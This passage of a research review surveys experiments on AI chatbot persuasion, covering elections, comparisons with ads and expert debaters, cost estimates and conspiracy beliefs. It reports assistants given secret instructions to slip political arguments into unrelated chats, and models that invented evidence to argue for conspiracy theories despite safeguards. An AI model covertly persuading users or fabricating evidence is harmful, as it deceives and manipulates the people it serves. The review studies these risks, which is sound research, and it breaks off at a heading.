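Opinions of presidential candidates are a harder test, since most voters have heard a lot about them and many have already decided. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one or the other of the two leading candidates in a national election. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other). After the conversations, the two groups differed by 2.9 points in the United States in 2024, and by 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland in 2025.

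Each of these numbers is the gap between two groups whose chatbots argued for opposite sides, so the effects are smaller than they look next to the British ones. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved opinions by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other countries. David Rand, a co-author, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

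The paper suggests that Americans moved less because they already knew so much about Donald Trump. An experiment on a less familiar question supports this. Before Massachusetts voted on legalising psychedelic drugs, 501 residents talked with a chatbot. Among people without a strong view, those who heard the case for legalisation and those who heard the case against ended up 22.7 points apart. Strong opponents who heard the case for it moved 14.8 points towards it relative to a control group, but there were only 99 such people, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 24.

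The Canadian and Polish experiments also included chatbots instructed to persuade without facts or evidence, which mostly told stories instead. With these chatbots, the difference in opinion between people who heard opposing sides fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence that facts matter than a correlation would be. Removing most of the personalisation in Poland reduced the effect by 1.6 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, which is too wide to show whether personalisation matters.

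The researchers added these tests during peer review, according to the referees' reports, which the journal published under the manuscript's title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The first version covered only the United States and Massachusetts, and inferred the role of facts from the strategies the chatbots happened to use. One referee objected that this was merely correlational. Two others, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out that the chatbots were unsurprisingly polite and fact-based, since the researchers had told them to be. The researchers responded with the experiments in Canada and Poland.

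A referee then questioned the new instruction, which forbade the chatbot to use "rationality" and "critical thinking" as well as counterevidence. The referee called this "extremely lobotomizing". A chatbot with this instruction may be unpersuasive because it argues badly in general. The authors added examples of its replies to the supplement, but the objection still has some force. To answer it, researchers would need to test a chatbot that reasons well without citing evidence.

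Other objections concerned whether a shift of a few points matters. A committed Kamala Harris supporter whose certainty falls from 100 per cent to 98 would still vote for her. Lin and colleagues had also asked participants how they would vote that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked with the AI advocating for her than among those who had talked with the one advocating for Trump. In Canada, the corresponding figures were 8.4 for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. These figures still measure stated intentions rather than actual votes. Referees also worried that people who agree to chat with an AI in a survey are unusually open to it. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have put them on their guard or made them more cooperative.

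About a third of the American effect remained after 41 days. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two referees of the published article, treats this as an answer to the criticism that such shifts are too volatile to matter.

### Against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues compared their results with advertising experiments that other teams had run on other people. Chen and colleagues put an advertisement and four chatbots into the same experiment, and then tested newer models in a second one, with 19,145 participants in all. In the first, some people watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which an advocate argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the question with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points,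 and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. (These are shares of people, not shifts on a 100-point scale.)

In a second comparison, on the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead took the advertisement's effect from their own earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. On that basis, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's was 5.9.

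The chatbots' lead may be partly due to the longer time people spent with them. In a typical conversation of seven exchanges, the chatbot wrote 614 words, more than anyone could say in a one-minute video. The comparison is fair for a campaign that wants to know the effect of one completed contact, but it does not show that a minute of chat persuades more than a minute of advertising.

Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, with OpenAI's and Google's models in between. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the opinions of 16.7 per cent of people, while Grok 4 shifted those of 10.7 per cent. The ranking was nearly the same on both issues.

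More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from instructing models to use facts, even though they copied the instruction word for word from the British study. It seemed to help Claude and Grok somewhat, but it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Larger shifts in opinion were not associated with the use of sources and numbers, but they were associated with calls to action, such as suggesting that the user phone a state representative. The shift may well have led to the call to action rather than the reverse, since a chatbot has more reason to suggest a phone call once the user has begun to agree.

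Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had changed since the earlier studies. Newer models may already use as many facts as is helpful, so asking for more only makes them tedious. Researchers could check this without recruiting new participants by counting the claims in the existing conversations. If GPT-5 made more claims under the information instruction and persuaded less, then information density cannot be the general explanation. If it made fewer claims, or made claims about side issues, the two sets of results may be compatible.

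### Against expert humans

For years, studies found AI and people about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. It found no difference between AI and people in their influence on attitudes or behaviour, although AI was less effective at changing intentions. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2023 to 2025 also found them roughly equal. These averages combine strong and weak models, and the studies often compared them with whoever the researchers could recruit.

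In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with more skilled human persuaders. In four experiments covering 18,978 conversations, people discussed one of ten British policy questions, or later a charity, with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The team recruited talented amateurs through a four-round tournament, keeping roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants. It also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The team offered prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues.

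| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | About three hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About eight paid hours of research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
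| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*Effects are shifts on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about a neutral subject. The lead over coached debaters is measured against the AI in the same experiment; on that basis the lead before coaching was 6.0.*

Forty-three of the debaters received coaching in which they could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

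The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits, the estimated difference in persuasion was zero, with an uncertainty of less than two points either way.

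In the final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children at the end of a conversation. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Facts about the issue had produced few signatures in the petition experiments, so the team told the AI to give facts about what a single donation achieves. The experiment tried no other strategy with the AI, so it cannot show whether those facts made the difference.

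When the researchers went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered participants a new bonus, and those who had talked with the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it than the others.

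The conditions also favored the AI in some respects, because all the conversations were in text and between strangers. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written arguments, but this also stopped the humans from pasting in the prepared material a real campaigner would use. A friend, a family doctor or a good speaker might be more persuasive in person than any of these experts were in text.

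### Rival explanations

AI may persuade people because it supplies so much information, because it tailors its message to the listener, because it holds a conversation, or because people don't argue with a machine as they would with a person. More than one of these explanations may be true.

The contests with experts provide the best support for the information account. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and the unrestricted one made about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders no longer clearly differed in effect. People also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, but only half as much lower on enjoyment.

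One comparison in the same data fits this explanation less well. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent, which implies a new total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or they may have persuaded people in ways that counting claims doesn't capture. The number of facts still seems to explain a large part of AI's advantage, but not to be the only thing that makes a conversation persuasive.

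Even if the number of facts is the cause, it could work in several ways. Each fact may persuade a little. A long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, or people may take its length as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing its contents. The last possibility would weaken Stafford's case for optimism. The data do not distinguish between the three.

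Tailoring has done poorly in most tests. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, gave GPT-4 each participant's answers to a long list of questions, including religion, income, job and party, and had it write a message for that person. Other participants got a message written without this information. Both kinds of message moved attitudes by a few points in two American experiments with about 1,800 people each, one on immigration and the other on political opinions in the classroom. The tailored messages had no clear advantage. Together with the gain of 0.4 points in the far larger British study, this suggests that knowing someone's profile adds little. These results provide less evidence about a different kind of tailoring, in which the chatbot answers the objection the user has just raised. That kind was associated with larger shifts in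 the American election experiment, but the researchers had not assigned it at random.

The studies seem to contradict each other on whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. In the British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, an increase of 41 per cent. With GPT-4.5, the increase was 52 per cent. Argyle and colleagues found no such gain from a six-turn conversation, although their experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points. They also tried motivational interviewing, in which the chatbot asks questions and lets people find their own reasons to change. They had expected this to work best, but it was often the weakest approach.

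The results may conflict because the teams held different things constant. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in the single messages and the conversations, while a seven-turn conversation in the British study had room for much more material than 200 words. Dialogue may therefore help mainly by delivering more information to someone who would never read a long essay. But other explanations are possible, because the American experiments also used an older model and two of the most divisive subjects in the country, and participants always heard the side they disagreed with.

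The last possible explanation is that people are reluctant to argue with a machine. A referee of the election study suggested a version of this, that people may see a machine as more objective than a person and so resist it less. In Canada, participants who trusted AI more did move further, but this analysis was exploratory and not planned in advance. The contests with experts don't rule the idea out either. Slowing the AI made it less persuasive, but it also raised participants' ratings of how human the AI seemed by 7.5 points. The result therefore fits the idea that people lower their guard with machines as well as it fits the idea that facts persuade them.

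There are still reasons to doubt this explanation. The number of claims also distinguished more persuasive humans from less persuasive ones, where no machine was involved. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. A related possibility is that long, instant replies give people no time to think of counterarguments. Opinions formed with so little thought should fade quickly, but the AI kept 14 per cent of its effect over the following months while the human persuaders kept 5 per cent, so the difference at least does not support this explanation.

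### What would settle the mechanism

Researchers have so far varied the model's instructions or the length or speed of its messages, and each of these changes several things at once. A decisive experiment would vary the number of claims directly. The same model would write messages of equal length at the same speed, some with five checkable facts and some with thirty. Reasoning or examples would fill the remaining space. If thirty facts persuaded no better than five, the information account would be wrong, at least in its present form.

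To find out how the number of facts affects opinions, researchers should make some of those facts true but trivial. If people respond to the trivial facts as strongly as to relevant ones, they are treating the length of the list as a cue.

To test the reluctance to argue with machines, researchers could tell half of the participants that they are talking with a person and the other half that they are talking with an AI, regardless of which is true. They would have to explain the deception afterwards. To isolate the effect of dialogue, some participants could read a conversation the chatbot had with somebody else. They would receive the same facts in the same order, but no replies to their own objections, so any remaining difference would be due to taking part. The experiment should include several models, since an instruction that improves Claude's results can worsen GPT-5's, and a result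 from one company's model may not hold for another's.

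## Whether persuasion carries over from paid experiments to ordinary use

Survey experiments measure whether people accept a persuasive message, but not how many would receive it in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate both with a framework published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026.

Two survey experiments with 10,417 people measured acceptance. In the first, a conversation with Claude raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was equally persuasive. Claude was as persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI as when it posed as another participant.

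### What an audience costs

Chen and colleagues then estimated what a campaign would pay for each voter it persuaded. Survey participants had to watch the video, but people can skip or ignore an advertisement on YouTube, so the team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive there. The median answer was 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 60 per cent. The team used the lowest answer, which reduced the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 viewings. At $50 per thousand viewings, each persuaded voter would cost $100.

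A chatbot can persuade only people who are willing to talk to it. Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including computing costs. If each conversation had the full lasting effect of 5 percentage points, persuading one voter would cost about $74 ($3.68 ÷ 0.05). Offering people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, reduced it to $48.

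These figures do not show that chatbots are cheaper, because Chen and colleagues discounted the video's effect by 99 per cent and the chatbot's not at all. If the video kept 14 per cent of its effect, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14 per cent, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbot's effect. Transcripts suggested that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

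The response rates are more informative, since the team observed them directly. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73, or fewer than one in a hundred, sent the chatbot at least two messages. A political campaign may get an even lower rate, because people tend to respond better to a university. Tadepalli cites a campaign that had chatbots text voters before the 2026 midterm elections and got replies from 1.7 per cent of them.

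### How often people raise politics

The company behind a popular chatbot does not have to pay for an audience, but it needs conversations in which a political argument would fit. Several analyses of usage logs estimate how common these conversations are. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week in September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic published for April and May. Zu's *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies 4.3 million conversations, most of them with ChatGPT, from three public collections.

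| Conversations | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, US, April and May 2026 | Politics is the main subject | About 0.5% |
| Claude, US, September 2026 | Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude, US, September 2026 | Concerns elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, US, September 2026 | Asks whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% |
| Claude, US, Election Day 2026 | Touches on politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
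| Claude, US, Election Day 2026 | Concerns elections or voting | More than 5% |
| Three public collections, 2023 to 2025 | Engages with public power or government, including official forms | 3.9% |

The shares differ by a factor of ten or more, largely because the definitions vary. None of them describes chatbot users in general, since the public collections come from self-selected users and Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's. In all the sources, though, people mostly wanted information or help with a task. Only 3 per cent of the political conversations in the spring data ended in advice or a recommendation.

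Political conversations can be a small share of chatbot use and still involve many people, because a daily user may ask about politics only once. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a survey of 1,892 registered voters in May 2026, 15 per cent planned to seek political information from chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13 per cent of American adults already got news from them.

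Conversations about elections were about ten times as common on Election Day as in late September. Anthropic also reports that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure. Voters have weaker opinions about such contests than about presidential candidates, so a biased answer could have the most influence there.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

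A company could also have its chatbot bring up a political subject while helping with something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in a field experiment published in November 2026. They built an assistant that could search the web, write code, produce images and hold spoken conversations, using two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

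Participants first used the assistant for four weeks, because people might trust a familiar chatbot more than a new one. They completed weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and those who already used another chatbot could bring their preferences with them. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- 1,422 people received an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their existing opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
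- 1,106 people continued with the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people also continued with the ordinary assistant, but at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside a survey.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is relevant to conversations about jobs, money and automation. The secret instructions allowed the assistant to raise it at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fit naturally. All participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

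The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. All three groups saw these changes, so they alone could not produce a difference between the groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had encountered basic income at least once. The assistant had mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

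The covert arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 SD on a three-question scale, or 0.05 points on the five-point answer scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. The 95 per cent interval for the covert effect runs from zero to 0.069 SD, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

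### Why rarity does not explain the gap

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never encountered the arguments. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than the 60 per cent above because some mentions of basic income did not argue that side.) The effect on people who actually received an argument was therefore about:

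0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The calculation assumes that the secret instructions affected opinions only through these arguments. The interval runs from zero to about 0.14 SD, so even its upper end is well below the 0.36 SD of the open conversation.

If incomplete exposure were the only reason for the tenfold gap, the people exposed would have moved by 0.36 SD, and the whole covert group by an average of 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The observed effect was less than a fifth of that. Incomplete exposure therefore explains a factor of about two, and the weaker effect on the people exposed explains the remaining factor of about five.

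The effect was probably weaker in part because the arguments were so short. In conversations where the covert assistant raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The arguments also came while the user was trying to do something else.

Forgetting probably also contributed. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument might have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations gave an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. But this analysis was not planned in advance, and people who talk about money just before a survey may differ from others. In the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, a conversation kept a little under 60 per cent of its effect after five weeks. If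 the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.2 SD, still three times the covert effect.

Part of the gap may also come from how people answer surveys. Those who had the open conversation answered the same questions just before and just after a chatbot plainly tried to change their answers, and some may have given the answers they thought were wanted. The comparison group also answered twice, but their chat in between was about autumn and gave no hint of which answers were wanted.

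Covert persuasion can work when people discuss a subject at some length, so secrecy itself does not seem to have been the obstacle. During the weeks of familiarisation, Kalla and his co-authors gave some participants an assistant with hidden instructions to present social media as good for mental health, and gave others one instructed to be balanced. Participants then discussed social media with their assistant because the researchers paid them to. The hidden instructions shifted opinions by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and had almost vanished after nine.

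The researchers offer further evidence that acceptance was weak, though this evidence is itself weak. Using conversations from before the experiment, they predicted which participants would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third were no more persuaded. An experiment of this size could not reliably detect the expected difference, because if every persuasive conversation had added the same small amount, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD.

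The tenfold gap also averages two quite different results. People who opposed basic income, and so heard arguments for it, moved by 0.057 SD under covert persuasion and 0.22 SD after the open conversation, a ratio of about one to four. For supporters, who heard arguments against it, the figures were 0.022 and 0.42 SD, or about one to nineteen. The assistant worked in arguments for basic income more easily and made them more directly, whereas its arguments against often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. This comparison is post hoc and the covert estimates are imprecise, but the results suggest that covert persuasion depends a good deal on how well the message fits into everyday conversation.

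### What users noticed

Even these brief remarks made people view the assistant somewhat less favorably. Compared with people who had the ordinary version throughout, the covert group rated it 0.13 SD higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 SD higher on bias. Their willingness to recommend it to a friend and their inclination to keep using it were each 0.11 SD lower.

These were differences in what people said. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others and reported the same trust in the assistant. Because the researchers paid for ten conversations a week, people who were losing interest had a reason to stay. An unpaid user could leave at once, but might also put up with a little bias in an otherwise useful product, so the experiment does not show how many customers a company would lose.

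Users would probably like the assistant's replies less if it argued more openly. Participants' ratings of how much the assistant was trying to persuade them were 1.55 SD higher for the open conversation than for the chat about autumn. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to messages that users had sent to the covert assistant, and scored both versions with a model trained to predict which replies people like. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher.

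### How far the result extends

Several features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would usually be. Few people have settled views on basic income, and conversations on the researchers' platform offered more chances to bring it up than to bring up most other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion. The payments and the suggested questions created more of these chances. An attempt to change opinions about abortion would presumably be less successful.

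Other features made persuasion harder. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a company could. Participants had also consented to a study in which they might encounter persuasive material, which could have put them on their guard. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, suggests that the experiments by Chen and colleagues may have had the opposite effect, because a chatbot could seem more neutral as part of a scientific study. Four weeks may also be too short to build the trust that some people have in a chatbot they have used for years. Participants who trusted the assistant beforehand moved more than those who did not (0.060 against 0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

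The biggest gap in the evidence concerns people who raise politics themselves. In the experiment, the assistant waited for a chance to mention basic income in passing. A company that wanted to influence an election could instead slant its answers only to people who asked about a candidate or ballot measure. They would read the answer attentively because they had asked for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla expect such people to be hard to persuade, which is plausible for party politics but less so for a judicial race the voter knows nothing about.

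People who fear AI's power to persuade can also reply that more people are using chatbots. According to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*, about half of American adults now use them, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily. Small effects can also decide close elections. The researchers estimate that the covert arguments would have moved 1 per cent of votes in a referendum on basic income, which would change the margin by 2 points if all those votes went from one side to the other.

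This reply has some merit, but that estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. It also applies to people who held many conversations with a single chatbot that always argued against their opinion. A company that wanted a particular result would gain little from users who already agreed with it, and nothing from people who used a competitor or no chatbot. The effect on the whole electorate would therefore be smaller than in the experiment. Growing use would raise it only if the growth came in conversations where people are open to political influence.

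### The experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would use an assistant that people already rely on, and would not pay them for each week of heavy use. It would randomly assign them to the ordinary assistant or one of three altered versions. The first would mention a policy in passing, as in the basic income experiment. The second would slant its answers only when users raised the policy themselves. The third would use a model trained for persuasion and argue as forcefully as a company might risk. Researchers would record every exposure, whether people kept using the assistant, and their opinions weeks after the last conversation. Some users of the ordinary assistant would have one openly persuasive conversation and be questioned after the same delay as everyone else, so that forgetting could not explain any difference between the groups. The basic income study planned a second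 survey after four weeks to measure how long both effects lasted, but the researchers cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

If the forceful version or the slanted answers moved opinions by, say, 0.15 SD without driving people away, the survey experiments would be good evidence of a risk in ordinary use. If the effects stayed near 0.03 SD, or people left as soon as the arguments became strong enough to change opinions, the sceptics would be right. The study would need to be large. The basic income experiment had 2,566 people in its main comparison, and halving the margin of error would take about four times as many for that comparison alone.

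Such an experiment would also be hard to run ethically, because the assistant would secretly argue politics with thousands of people. Participants would have to consent in advance to possible persuasion, as they did in the basic income study, and be told afterwards what the assistant had done. Researchers could reduce the risk of tipping public opinion by choosing a policy that was not on any ballot and having the assistant argue for it with half of the participants and against it with the other half, but they would still change some people's minds.

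## Whether AI persuades better towards truth than towards falsehood

If people respond to good reasons, persuasive AI could leave them better informed. A true claim usually has more evidence behind it than a false one, so its supporters can make the stronger case. They have often failed to, because nobody knows enough to answer every doubter on every subject. A language model can draw on information about almost every subject and produce arguments at almost no cost. Once everyone can use one, the quality of the available arguments should decide which side persuades people, which would favour the truth.

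This argument depends on listeners being able to tell real evidence from invented evidence, which they can seldom check during a conversation. If a made-up statistic persuades as well as a real one, a liar has more material to choose from than an honest advocate, who is limited to real evidence. The truth would then have no advantage and might be at a disadvantage.

### Dialogues against conspiracy theories

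Much of the hope that AI can persuade people towards truth comes from an experiment in *Science*, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something else. Belief fell by about 20 per cent of its starting level, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims as true and the rest as misleading.

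The result surprised many psychologists, who had thought that conspiracy theories meet emotional or social needs that evidence cannot address. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello called it "cause for optimism about individual people's propensity and willingness to update their beliefs".

In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the paper described, and that an error in merging files had added stray rows to the public dataset. The study's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has held a corrected version since September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction in conspiracy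 beliefs is still about 20 per cent.

The authors produced the correction themselves, so replications are better evidence that the effect is real. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The other replications below all involve at least some of the original authors.

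In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the procedure with 2,193 Americans. Average belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by 14.6 in the second, compared with 1.4 in a control group. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it.

The researchers also changed the procedure one feature at a time. Belief fell about as far when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they called the exchange a debate, or when the AI wrote half as much. Only instructing the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning made a clear difference, reducing the fall to 3.8 points. These comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so some of the other features may matter a little.

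Conversations with shorter replies worked no worse, even though they contained about 18 factual claims instead of 26. This is relevant to the earlier finding that more claims go with more persuasion. The researchers suggest that having the right counterevidence matters more than having a lot of it.

People do not seem to be persuaded merely because they are talking with a machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that the AI was a human expert, and its arguments reduced these participants' belief about as much as they reduced the others'.

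The method has also worked on beliefs closely tied to identity. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and belief fell most among those who had held it most strongly. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (2025), in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that the method weakened belief in these theories and improved opinions of Jews among people who had started with unfavourable ones. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported that study.

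The hopeful argument implies that AI should persuade less well where little evidence exists, and two experiments on breaking news fit this. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an unrelated chat, dialogues with the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by 7.0 and 7.5 points, roughly half the 13-point effect in the second of the two experiments on familiar theories. The participants and models also differed, so the lack of evidence may not fully explain the smaller effect. When almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the AI relied less on facts and more on asking questions and urging caution.

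In both experiments, other participants read a list of the known facts, which reduced belief by only about one point more than the unrelated chat did. In *Just the Facts*, a single message replying to the participant's own reasons had an estimated 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect. Facts may therefore need to address a person's own reasons for holding a belief.

It is less clear whether talking with the AI made people more resistant to later conspiracy theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, participants who had talked with the debunking AI were less likely to hold conspiratorial beliefs about a second attempt. A preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no such effect on beliefs about a later church shooting, although general conspiracy beliefs were about 3 points lower.

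### The same method in reverse

All of these experiments had the AI argue for the truth, so they can't show that arguing for falsehood would have been less persuasive. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, revised in July) tested persuasion in both directions on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. They allowed it to invent evidence in all but one experiment.

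| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
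| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

*Changes are in points on a 100-point scale. An AI system with web access checked the claims.*

Without the instruction to be accurate, neither direction had a consistent advantage. GPT-4o was about equally persuasive in both directions, while Claude was more persuasive when arguing for conspiracies and Gemini when arguing against them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since standard GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to. In the first two experiments, people also thought that the AI arguing for the conspiracy made better arguments and gave them more new information than the AI arguing against it.

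In one result, large shifts in belief were more common towards the truth than away from it. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because participants started at 55 on average and more of them had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

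Models that made more false claims were not clearly more persuasive. Claude's claims were half as likely to be false as Grok's or Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief by at least as much. This agrees with the British finding that a model told to make things up became no more persuasive. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracies and was free to invent evidence, even the most accurate quarter of its conversations raised belief by about 11 points. An advocate can mislead with true statements by choosing those that sound suspicious and leaving out the context, a practice known as paltering. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, which depends on true facts leading people to true conclusions.

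An automated check rated 91 per cent of the theories in these experiments as false and 2 per cent as true, so the AI that argued for a theory was nearly always wrong and agreeing with something the participant found partly plausible. If people welcome agreement, this may have made the false arguments more persuasive and hidden an advantage for true ones.

### Where an advantage can come from

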